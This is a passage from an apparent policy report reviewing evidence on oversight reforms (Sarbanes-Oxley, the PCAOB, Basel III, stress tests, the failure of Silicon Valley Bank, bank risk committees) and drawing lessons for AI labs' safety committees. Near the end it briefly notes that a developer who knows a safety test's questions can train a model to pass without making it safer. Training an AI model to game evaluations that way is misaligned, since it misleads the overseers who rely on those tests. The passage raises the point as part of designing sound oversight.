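The $75 million line has also helped to test the common complaint that the Act made managers afraid to take risks. Albuquerque and Zhu found that investment had fallen by similar amounts in companies on either side of the line. The decline had begun by 1999, three years before the Act. Two early studies had seemed to show damage from the Act, because they compared American companies with British and Canadian ones and found that the Americans had cut investment after 2002. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that these comparisons probably reflected an American trend with other causes.

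Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used the same exemption and found that companies subject to section 404 went on to produce fewer patents than exempt companies, and that their patents received fewer citations. The effect was larger at companies that were short of money or more likely to be sued. This doesn't contradict the result on investment, because a company can spend as much as before but choose safer projects. It does suggest that the rule discouraged some useful work at small companies.

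Some companies may have escaped the Sarbanes-Oxley rules by leaving the stock market. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, studied how often private buyers acquired public companies. In the year after the Act, private buyers became more common for small American companies than for similar foreign ones. Once a company leaves the market, its accounts drop out of later studies of whether accounts improved.

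### What exempt companies missed

The SEC extended the deadline for small companies several times. These companies eventually had to file the managers' report required by section 404(a), but in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from the auditor's check. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies from that check for up to five years.

About 28% of companies exempt from the auditor's check reported ineffective controls, compared with about 4.5% of companies subject to it, according to an SEC staff study quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights. Some of this gap probably existed from the start, since small companies have fewer accountants. But companies subject to the check also had more reason to fix their controls before the auditor arrived.

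Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies together saved nearly $400 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, while companies that failed to find and repair weak controls lost more than $700 million in future earnings. Investors also continued to overvalue companies with undisclosed weaknesses, by more than $900 million in total, but this was mostly a delay in recognising losses rather than a new loss. The first two figures therefore give the better comparison, and they suggest that the exemption cost more than it saved, although any estimate of undisclosed weaknesses relies on a statistical model of which companies were hiding them.

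Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance*, found that the permanent exemption lowered the value of the companies it covered, whereas Iliev found that compliance made small companies less valuable. The findings differ partly because Iliev measured the expensive first version of the rule, while the permanent exemption came after the PCAOB had made compliance cheaper. Some exempt companies paid for the auditor's check anyway, apparently to show investors that they had nothing to hide.

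A cheaper version of the rule, which requires managers to report on internal controls but doesn't require an auditor's check, may have provided part of the benefit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* studied companies worth less than $150 million. When the smaller ones had to start filing the managers' report, serious misstatements became less likely, and the improvement was bigger than at slightly larger companies that were already complying. The smaller companies had more room to improve, which probably explains some of the difference.

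The law's most criticised provision was revised, although Romano's theory would suggest that it would persist unchanged. Congress had given a regulator the power to revise the details, and in 2007 the regulator used it to make the auditor's check cheaper without removing it. The later exemptions look more like the erosion that Coffee describes, since the 2010 exemption removed the check for the companies that seem to have needed it most.

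### Better accounts, and new ways to mislead

Most of the evidence on companies of all sizes compares the years before and after 2002, and by that comparison accounts improved. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), whose results Coates and Srinivasan summarise, studied two ways managers make profits look better than they are.

Suppose a company has promised investors a profit of $100 million and is heading for $96 million. Its managers could raise the reported profit by $4 million, without changing anything in the business, by deliberately overestimating how much of their overdue bills customers will pay. Accountants call such estimates *accruals*. Or the managers could postpone $4 million of research until January. The accounts would be accurate, but the company would have delayed work it thought worthwhile.

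Cohen, Dey and Lys found that earnings manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 to 2002, then fell sharply. Manipulation through real business decisions had been declining before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but rose after it, offsetting part of that drop. Managers switched methods because an auditor can challenge an unrealistic estimate of unpaid bills but has no grounds to object to a smaller research budget. Shareholders were better informed, but decisions like these left some of their companies slightly worse off.

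Other measures improved too. Auditors uncovered 24% of detected corporate frauds after the Act, up from 6% before. Companies restated their accounts more often at first, as auditors found old errors, and then less often. The share of companies whose auditors judged their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010.

That last figure is hard to interpret. Companies may have repaired their controls, but the PCAOB had also reduced the work required of auditors in 2007, and auditors who check less find fewer problems. The timing also doesn't show that the Act caused the rest of the improvement, because in the same period stock exchanges tightened their rules, prosecutors became more aggressive, and investors had just learned to distrust numbers that were too smooth.

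A few studies do have a comparison group among larger companies. Arping and Sautner, also summarised by Coates and Srinivasan, looked at European companies listed in the United States, which had to follow parts of the Act. Financial analysts' forecasts for these companies became more accurate than forecasts for similar European companies without an American listing, but only once section 404 applied to foreign companies. There is similar evidence from an older rule. American banks had to report on their internal controls from 1992, and afterwards their reserves for bad loans became a better guide to the loans that went bad.

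Hidden fraud complicates these studies, because researchers normally count only the frauds that somebody catches. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to get around this problem. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to expose whatever Andersen had missed. From what the new auditors found, the researchers estimated that about 15% of public companies commit fraud in any given year, far more than regulators catch.

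Independence and disclosure did not make auditors good at judging risk. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean audit report on 28 January 2008, and the bank collapsed on 14 March. Auditors generally failed to identify the riskiest banks before the crisis, while short sellers, who bet on falling share prices, did somewhat better. Short sellers made money if they were right, while auditors had to decide whether the accounts followed the rules.

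### When outside directors help

The Act and the stock exchange rules that followed it also forced many companies to appoint more independent directors. According to Romano's summary of older research, independent boards did not improve company performance, and boards with too many outsiders might even harm it. However, the companies in these studies had chosen their own boards, which is a common weakness in such research.

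Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas used the new rules to get around this in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). Some companies already met the requirements, while others had to add outside directors whether or not they thought it was a good idea. The paper compared how the two groups performed after the rules changed.

On average, the extra outside directors made almost no difference to company performance, but they improved it where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it where information was hard to get. The researchers judged how hard it was to get information by how many financial analysts followed a company, how much their forecasts disagreed and how wrong those forecasts turned out to be.

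An outside director is more willing than an insider to challenge the chief executive but knows less about the business. If the director can catch up by reading a few reports, the company gains a critic with little downside. If the business is hard to learn, the director has to rely on what management says or make decisions without enough information, and may also have replaced somebody who understood the business.

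This is probably the most useful finding in this literature for anyone designing an AI lab's board. Outsiders find it hard to judge an unreleased model because the tests are technical, the company runs many of them itself, and experts disagree about what the results mean. By analogy, adding independent directors would do little unless the lab also made it easier for them to get information, for example by giving them their own technical staff or direct access to test results. However, the study measured profits and share prices, and a director who can't contribute to strategy might still be able to stop a reckless decision if somebody brings the evidence to the board.

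Results from South Korea are more favourable to independent directors. After the 1997 financial crisis, the country required public companies with assets above 2 trillion won to fill at least half their board seats with outsiders and to set up audit committees. Smaller public companies needed only a quarter. In *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Value* (2012), Bernard Black and Woochan Kim compared companies above and below this threshold and also used several other methods. They found that the stricter rules raised the value of the companies they covered. The methods broadly agreed, which makes a fluke less likely.

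Before the crisis, Korean boards had almost no outside directors, and founding families controlled many large companies in which they owned only a minority of the shares. Outside investors had good reason to fear that a family would move profits into its other businesses, so an outside director who prevented this would be worth a lot to them. Adding an outside director could prevent much less at an American company whose board was already mostly independent.

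In *Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2017), Larry Fauver and three co-authors studied board reforms in 41 countries. Because countries reformed at different times, they could compare companies in countries that had reformed with companies in countries that had not yet done so. Company values rose after the reforms. Rules on independent boards and audit committees accounted for the gain, while rules separating the jobs of chair and chief executive did not seem to help. Reforms that let companies comply or explain why they had not were followed by larger gains than rigid requirements were.

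The wider sample makes this result less dependent on one country's history, but the comparison is less controlled than Korea's because governments rarely change board rules alone. If a country also strengthens its courts or its securities regulator after a scandal, the estimated effect of the board rules may include some of the improvement from those other changes. Together, the three studies suggest that board independence helps most where insiders had been free to enrich themselves at the company's expense and where outsiders could find out about it.

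### The audit regulator after 2002

There is reasonable evidence that the PCAOB improved auditing, at least among small audit firms. Coates and Srinivasan describe research on 1,233 such firms, of which 607 stopped auditing public companies after the Act. The firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their new auditors. The researchers attribute this to the threat of PCAOB inspections. The PCAOB therefore improved auditing partly by prompting weak firms to leave before it inspected or disciplined them.

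The PCAOB's independence proved less secure than its budget. Sarbanes-Oxley originally let the SEC dismiss PCAOB members only for misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection and left nearly everything else in place. The change had little effect at first, and in 2014 Coates and Srinivasan called the PCAOB "a durable part of the regulatory landscape". But in June 2021 the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke.

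In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out, so the PCAOB kept its legal powers. But the SEC again changed the PCAOB's leadership. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, stepped down that July at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, and the SEC appointed a successor in January 2026.

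Few AI safety committees have protections like the PCAOB's, which include a statute, its own source of funding and more than two decades of practice. Yet the PCAOB survived 2025 partly because of a rule limiting what a budget bill may contain, and its protections did not stop the SEC from deciding who ran it.

### From shareholders' losses to public safety

Most of these studies measure whether a reform made shareholders richer, but shareholders bear only part of the harm from a dangerous product. Suppose a safety committee at an AI lab would cost the company $1 billion in delayed releases and would remove a 1% chance of an accident causing $300 billion of damage. The company could lose at most $50 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business, and everyone else would bear the rest.

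The committee costs shareholders $1 billion and saves them an expected $500 million, so the share price should fall when the company announces it. But the committee is well worth having, because it reduces the total expected damage by $3 billion. A rise in the share price can be misleading too, since investors might welcome the abolition of a safety check that was protecting other people.

Evidence on accounting quality is more relevant to AI safety checks. Section 404 addressed managers' control over the information others use to judge them, a problem AI labs share. The studies show that compulsory reporting, checked by someone outside management, can make managers report more honestly. This is relevant to whether test results and incident reports reach a lab's directors intact.

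Accountants have advantages that safety testers lack. They work to detailed standards, and many of their mistakes come to light later, as when customers don't pay their bills. Researchers can therefore look back and measure whether earlier accounts were accurate. If a lab releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there will usually be no disaster, and a safety report that understated the risk will look as good as an honest one. The Andersen episode suggests a partial remedy, which is to have a new team with no stake in the first team's verdict test the same model.

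The shift from accruals to real business decisions also suggests that narrow rules can move risk to areas they don't cover. Managers who could no longer adjust an accounting estimate cut the research budget instead. Similarly, a lab whose committee can block only public releases might keep a worrying model for its own research. The lab's release record would improve, but the committee would have no say over the model's internal use.

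## Bank reforms after 2008: before-and-after evidence

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly changed how outsiders check a company's accounts. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which governments spent enormous sums rescuing banks, legislators and regulators tried to limit how much danger banks could get into. International bodies have since evaluated these reforms in detail. The United States loosened some of them, saw a large bank fail, and then loosened others, so banking offers evidence on both whether such reforms work and how long they last.

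Most of the rules come from the Dodd-Frank Act or from Basel III, a set of international standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, began developing Basel III in 2009. The Committee's standards aren't legally binding, so each country has to write them into its own rules.

### What the rules require

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, the funding it doesn't have to repay, most of it from shareholders. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of loans and bonds, funded by $95 billion from depositors and lenders and $5 billion from shareholders. If the loans lose $3 billion, the shareholders absorb the loss and the bank survives. If they lose $6 billion, the bank owes $1 billion more than it owns.

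Under Basel III, a bank needs common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, worth at least 4.5% of its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. It also needs a buffer of 2.5%, and the largest international banks need a further 1% to 3.5%. Since a bank may be wrong about which assets are safe, a separate rule requires capital worth at least 3% of its total exposures, without weighting them by risk. Banks can also fail by running out of cash, so they must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

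In a *stress test*, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. In the 2016 test's hypothetical recession, output fell by 6.25%, unemployment doubled and the stock market halved. The results now help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

Other reforms deal with bank failures. Large banks must help prepare plans for winding themselves up, and the biggest international ones must issue debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares. Their capital and this debt together must equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, so that investors rather than taxpayers pay for a failure. Dodd-Frank also placed American banks with at least $50 billion in assets under closer supervision.

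A bank's capital absorbs losses whether or not anyone predicted them, whereas a safety committee has to notice a danger and object in time. An AI lab's closest equivalent to capital is probably the containment around a model, which can limit the damage when people have misjudged the model. Stress tests and supervision are more like safety checks, because they depend on someone recognising a problem and being willing to act.

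### The official evaluations

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, evaluated the reforms aimed at "too big to fail" banks, which a government would probably rescue. People lend cheaply to a bank if they expect a rescue, and the bank can then take risks at the public's expense. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced this problem without serious side effects, although some gaps remained.

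The most direct measure of the too-big-to-fail problem is how much more cheaply big banks can borrow because of it. By this measure, the results of the reforms are not very impressive. The consultation version of the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) found that the advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis.

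Other market evidence was more encouraging. The price of insurance against a big bank's default had become more sensitive to how risky the bank was. Debt that the authorities could write off paid more interest than similar but safer debt, and the gap was wider at riskier banks. Some investors evidently believed they could lose money. Total credit had grown about as fast as the economy, which is some evidence against the common warning that the reforms would severely restrict lending.

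There was little evidence on whether the plans for winding up a giant bank would work, because only three systemically important banks had recently gone through the process. Governments were still using public money to support smaller ones. The average giant global bank still had over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions. The economist Martin Hellwig was unpersuaded by the evaluation. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), he argued that too-big-to-fail "is still with us" and that the Board had taken too narrow a view of what capital does. Besides preventing bankruptcy, ample capital lets a bank absorb losses without dumping assets and dragging other banks down.

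The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) used a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison. It compared banks that the new rules affected heavily with banks that already nearly met them. Banks that started with the weakest capital and liquidity improved the most, and banks in general improved largely by adding capital rather than by shrinking. The cost of raising money also fell more at the weaker banks, presumably because investors considered them safer than before. Some evidence suggested that these banks expanded their lending more slowly, but it was not robust.

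This comparison is less convincing than the one around the $75 million threshold in Sarbanes-Oxley, because the banks that Basel III affected most were the weak ones. Weak banks had strong reasons to rebuild their capital after 2008 even without new rules, because lenders had just seen similar banks fail. The Committee adjusted for general trends and several other explanations, but it's hard to adjust for the fear the crisis caused.

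The period was also easy for banks. The Basel Committee's main data end in 2019, after years of low interest rates and fairly steady growth. Banks then came through the severe shock of Covid-19, but so did many businesses that governments were supporting with loans and grants. The Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* acknowledges that the effects of the reforms are difficult to separate from those of that support.

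Both bodies were also evaluating reforms they had helped write. The Financial Stability Board had six academics comment on its methods, which helps, but the conclusion would be more credible if people with no stake in the answer had reached it too.

### Why bank shares still looked risky

Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had no part in designing Basel III. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (2016), they asked whether investors were treating large banks as safer than before the crisis, and they reached a less reassuring conclusion.

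Average capital at the six largest American banks rose from 8.4% of risk-weighted assets to 13.3%. The annual volatility of their share prices fell less than this increase implied, from 24.7% to 20.7% in 2015, even though the overall market had also become calmer. When assets fall by 1%, a bank loses about 12% of its capital at the earlier level and about 7.5% at the later one, so volatility should have dropped to about 15.6%.

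| Average for the six largest US banks | Before the crisis | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price volatility | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Volatility compared with the market's | 1.55 times | 1.71 times |
| Future volatility implied by option prices | 22.9% | 23.0% |
| Implied chance that shares will be down by half in a year | 3.6% | 4.6% (2014) |
| Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt against default | $31,850 | $93,580 |

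Sarin and Summers think the main reason is that the banks' businesses had become less valuable. A bank that expects large profits is better protected against losses, because it can earn its way out of trouble or sell new shares at a good price. Accounting capital mostly leaves out this protection. Bulow (2016), in *Comments on Sarin and Summers (2016)*, gave the example of Goldman Sachs, which had doubled its tangible equity since the crisis while its share price had fallen by about a third. It was far better protected by the regulators' measure but only slightly better protected by the market's.

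Accounting capital had also misled regulators before. Shortly before it went bankrupt in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of 11.6%, well above the pre-crisis average for the six largest banks.

One reply, made in Roosevelt Forward's *Larry Summers Makes the Case for Higher Capital Requirements*, is that markets before 2008 were badly wrong about banks, so we learn little from a return to the risk levels of 2006. The article adds that *beta*, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, had been falling since 2013 at four of the big banks and was already below its level in the 1990s. Sarin and Summers agree that markets had underestimated the risk, but found that volatility and beta were high even compared with earlier periods. The two sides use similar data but cover different years and different groups of banks, and it isn't clear who is right.

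Default insurance may also have become more expensive partly because investors no longer expected a bailout, in which case the higher price would be a sign of success. But Sarin and Summers point out that this wouldn't explain why option prices also implied a greater chance of a collapse in the share price.

This evidence is not a case against the reforms. *Have big banks gotten safer* (Brookings, 2016) expresses "no doubt" that the system would have been much more fragile without them. Its findings are also compatible with the Basel Committee's, because banks may have been safer in 2015 than they would have been under the old rules and still no safer than people had believed them to be in 2006.

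All 34 banks that took the official stress test in 2017 passed. Sarin and Summers (2018), in *On Market-Based Approaches to the Valuation of Capital*, found that a test using market prices gave much less encouraging results. They also noted that the banks' success had prompted calls for deregulation. A safety check can start to look unnecessary when everyone passes it, even if the check is why they pass.

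### The 2018 law

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old threshold covered ordinary regional banks whose failure would not endanger the country. The argument had some merit, and a fixed dollar threshold does cover more banks as prices rise. But American consumer prices had risen only about 15% since 2010, which would have justified a threshold of roughly $58 billion.

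The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Instead, the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules for most of them in 2019, when Randal Quarles was its head of supervision. Congress and then the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules, which is close to the decline that Coffee's sine curve predicts.

Congress kept stress tests and capital requirements but changed which banks had to meet the strict version. AI labs' safety frameworks have the same weakness, because many of their safeguards apply only once a model crosses a capability threshold. A lab could weaken its framework by raising that threshold, without changing any of the safeguards.

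### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology start-ups and their investors. It grew rapidly when those companies were raising a lot of money, and it put much of their deposits into long-term bonds. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds start to pay 4%, and SVB held many such bonds. Accounting rules let a bank ignore these losses on bonds it intends to keep until they mature, so SVB's reported capital looked healthy.

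On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators closed the bank two days after the announcement. It was the second-biggest bank failure in American history at the time. SVB had about $200 billion in assets, between the old threshold and the new one.

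Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led a review of what had gone wrong. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also found that the Fed's own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to get the problems they found fixed. According to KQED, the review also concluded that the loosening of rules in 2019, together with a shift towards less assertive supervision, had let the problems grow.

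### Would the old rules have prevented it?

RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes Barr's review, which concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. Under the old rules, SVB would have needed more capital and more assets that it could sell quickly. Either would have helped when customers wanted their money back.

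Critics thought the review was an attempt to blame others. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. These made the bonds lose value, but every bank faced the same increases and most survived. A better objection is that the Federal Reserve's main stress scenarios in those years featured recessions with falling interest rates, so SVB might have passed comfortably even if the old threshold had required it to take the test.

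The claim about less assertive supervision is the hardest to assess. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called it one of the review's most interesting conclusions and also one of the most "nebulous". A legislature's repeal of a rule is recorded in a dated vote, but there may be no document showing that supervisors became slower to press a bank because they sensed that their superiors would not back them.

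The dispute continues. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who now leads supervision, called for an independent review in June 2023, and the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences is carrying it out. In its initial findings, released in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and decision-making spread across too many people, but not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. However, Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes this first report as largely a reassessment of three earlier government reviews.

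A second report, this time based on interviews with current and former officials, followed on 30 November. It found that supervisors had known about serious weaknesses at SVB months before it failed, and had done a lot of work without fixing the central problem, the bank's exposure to interest rates. According to 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), it also found that the Federal Reserve's difficulties were long-standing and not specific to any official or policy. Two more reports are due, the last in early 2027.

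Neither review came from a neutral party, since Barr was criticising rules that his predecessor had loosened and Bowman is loosening rules now. Their most reliable finding is therefore the one they share, that supervisors saw the danger but did not make SVB deal with it. Bowman says supervisors knew at least nine months before the collapse, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

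That finding doesn't rule out the 2018 law as a contributing cause, though. A supervisor who can show that a bank is breaking a rule has a much easier job than one who has to persuade the bank that a lawful strategy is unwise. Clear rules matter more when supervisors are hesitant. The old rules would probably have made the failure less likely or less costly, but we can't tell from a single failure by how much.

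SVB's case bears most on two of the six criteria for a working check, durability and resources. The stricter regime lasted eight years before Congress moved most regional banks out of it. Supervisors then did not keep up with the bank's rapid growth. They also failed the criterion of use, because they had enough information to see the main danger well before the bank collapsed but did not intervene forcefully enough.

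### After the failure, more loosening

In 2023 it looked as though SVB's collapse would reverse the trend. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) lists the tighter rules and supervision that Barr wanted. Regulators proposed to complete Basel III with rules that would have raised capital requirements by about 16% for covered banks. The banks lobbied hard against this, and a softer version in 2024 would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but neither version took effect.

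By 2025 regulators had moved from tightening bank rules to loosening them. That November, they eased an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. In March 2026 they replaced the 2023 proposal with one that would lower capital requirements by about 5%. *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (中财网, 2026) calls this a major victory for the banks. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

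In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted six to one to change its stress tests too. It will average each bank's results over two years and invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a bank's estimated loss rises from 2% of its risk-weighted assets to 4%, its requirement will at first reflect a loss of 3%. Averaging protects banks from sudden swings caused by quirks in the model, but it also delays the response when a bank really has become riskier.

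Publishing the models involves a similar trade-off. Outsiders can find mistakes in them and banks can plan ahead, but banks can also learn which assets' risks the models underestimate and buy more of those assets. AI safety tests have the same problem, since a developer that knows the questions can train an AI model to pass without making it safer.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' overall decline in capital in the June 2026 stress test was the smallest since the Federal Reserve redesigned the tests in 2020. The result was similar in 2016, when the banks' common equity fell only from 12.3% to 8.4% in an imaginary catastrophe, and Bulow wondered whether this was due more to the banks or to the test.

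Bowman is also revising the size thresholds, which are fixed dollar amounts. The Federal Reserve is designing a system that would adjust them every five years. If the adjustments only keep pace with prices or the economy, this seems sensible and might remove one excuse for another fivefold increase like the one in 2018.

So far the record supports Coffee more than Romano, but not completely. The rules for regional banks, which few voters had heard of, were the first to be weakened. Their stricter treatment lasted less than a decade, and even a major bank failure produced only a brief push to tighten the rules again. But Basel III's basic minimums and the annual tests for the largest banks have survived, and a 5% cut would leave those banks with far more capital than they had in 2007.

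Bowman has drawn a different lesson from SVB about how supervisors should work. The second independent report found that dividing power between the Federal Reserve's board and its regional banks had weakened supervision. According to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好* (2026), Bowman is replacing committee decisions with decisions that a named person is accountable for. By contrast, companies usually set up a committee after a disaster of their own.

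## Board safety and risk committees created after failures

The closest older parallel to an AI lab's safety committee is a board committee on risk or product safety. Its members are directors who meet several times a year to judge dangers that the company's staff understand better. Most of the statistical evidence comes from banks, because the Dodd-Frank Act required many of them to create such committees while others already had one. Outside banking, the evidence is individual cases, most of them famous because something went wrong.

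### Risk managers and losses in 2008

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk management each year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts from its public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

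This is largely a measure of status. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is presumably harder to ignore than one who earns a tenth as much. By 2008 the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another, because all of the banks had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994.

The main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation improvement in score was associated with 13% less tail risk. That would reduce the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but wouldn't save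 a bank that was about to fail.

It is less clear how strong risk managers achieved this. Their banks initially appeared to have held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a more careful adjustment for bank size.

### Cautious banks may choose strong committees

Banks chose their own risk controls, so these results, like those of the older audit committee studies, could be biased in either direction. Cautious boards may both avoid bad loans and pay their risk officers well, or banks that plan to take large risks may hire stronger risk managers.

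Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to see which was more likely. The banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker controls than other banks over the next decade and improved them no faster. If banks matched their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened their controls the most. The result suggests that some banks are cautious and others aggressive, and that even a severe crisis doesn't change them much.

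Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that stays constant, but not the effect of a change in culture, as when a new chief executive sells the risky loans and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes don't explain the whole result, but the researchers concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

Dodd-Frank offered a better test, because it required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee whether or not their boards wanted one. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but that neither the committees nor the chief risk officers required at larger banks caused the drop.

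The main comparison was between banks that had to create a committee and banks that already had one. If committees reduce risk, it should have fallen more at the banks that had to create one. A second comparison was between banks just above the $10 billion line and banks just below it. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to use this second method on chief risk officers. A later summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), covers 120 variations on these comparisons, with five measures of risk. The new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the variations and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect.

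### Why a compulsory committee might do nothing

A bank without a risk committee may not have needed one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that a bank which mostly lends to households and small firms can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives needs forecasts of possible losses. Accounting rules don't explain how to produce those forecasts, so someone on the board has to check whether they are any good.

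In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the study's sample had a risk committee. These banks tended to be bigger and more complex than the others and to have less capital. In 2007 and 2008, they did no better than the others on any measure of risk and did worse on one measure of profit.

From 2003 to 2018, banks that created a risk committee because of Dodd-Frank did not become less risky. Banks that had created one voluntarily lost less on their worst days, but their share prices became more volatile overall. The paper's abstract describes this as "lower risk", which leaves out the higher volatility. The clearest benefit appeared where committee members had relevant expertise. An increase from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, compared with an average level of about 0.5%. But the paper counted anyone with an MBA as an expert, and boards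 that choose to recruit experts are probably careful in other ways too.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. All 18 who answered the question said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, usually by phone as well as in person. They didn't describe chief executives getting in the way. On average, though, bank committees spent 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters, which left less time for the bank's actual risks.

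Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitor management. That may be right, but the committee chairs were describing their own diligence. Their answers on how often they disagreed with management about risk policy averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Management may have fixed the obvious problems before each meeting, or the committees may rarely have objected to anything.

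Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) notes that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all had separate risk committees when they failed in 2023. This proves little by itself, because more than 90% of large banks had such a committee from 2014 onwards. Silicon Valley Bank's lack of a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 is more telling, because chairs of other risk committees said they relied on that officer most.

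Outside supervision seems to matter more than a board risk committee. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, examined the 2018 law that exempted many large banks from stricter supervision. Risk, profits and market value all rose at the exempted banks. The law relaxed several requirements at once, and the data run into the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit, so this is not a clean comparison with the committee studies.

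### Four organisations that tried to repair their oversight

Statistics on banks can't show how a committee or safety office comes to miss a danger. Four well-documented cases help with that.

| | Failure | Reform | What happened next | Criteria that held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Two 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Board safety committee and a company-wide safety system | A door plug blew out in 2024 | Information and independence failed |
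| NASA | Loss of the shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Headquarters safety office | Loss of the shuttle Columbia, 2003 | Independence, authority and resources failed |
| US nuclear power | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, an industry inspection body | No comparable accident, but a serious near miss in 2002 | Information mostly held, while authority depended on others |
| Wells Fargo | Unauthorised customer accounts, exposed in 2016 | New directors and risk controls, under a federal limit on growth | Regulators lifted the limit in 2025 | Outside authority and durability held |

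### Boeing

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of its inspection and approval work. Fortune (2024) reports that critics in Congress accused managers of pressuring those employees to grant approvals.

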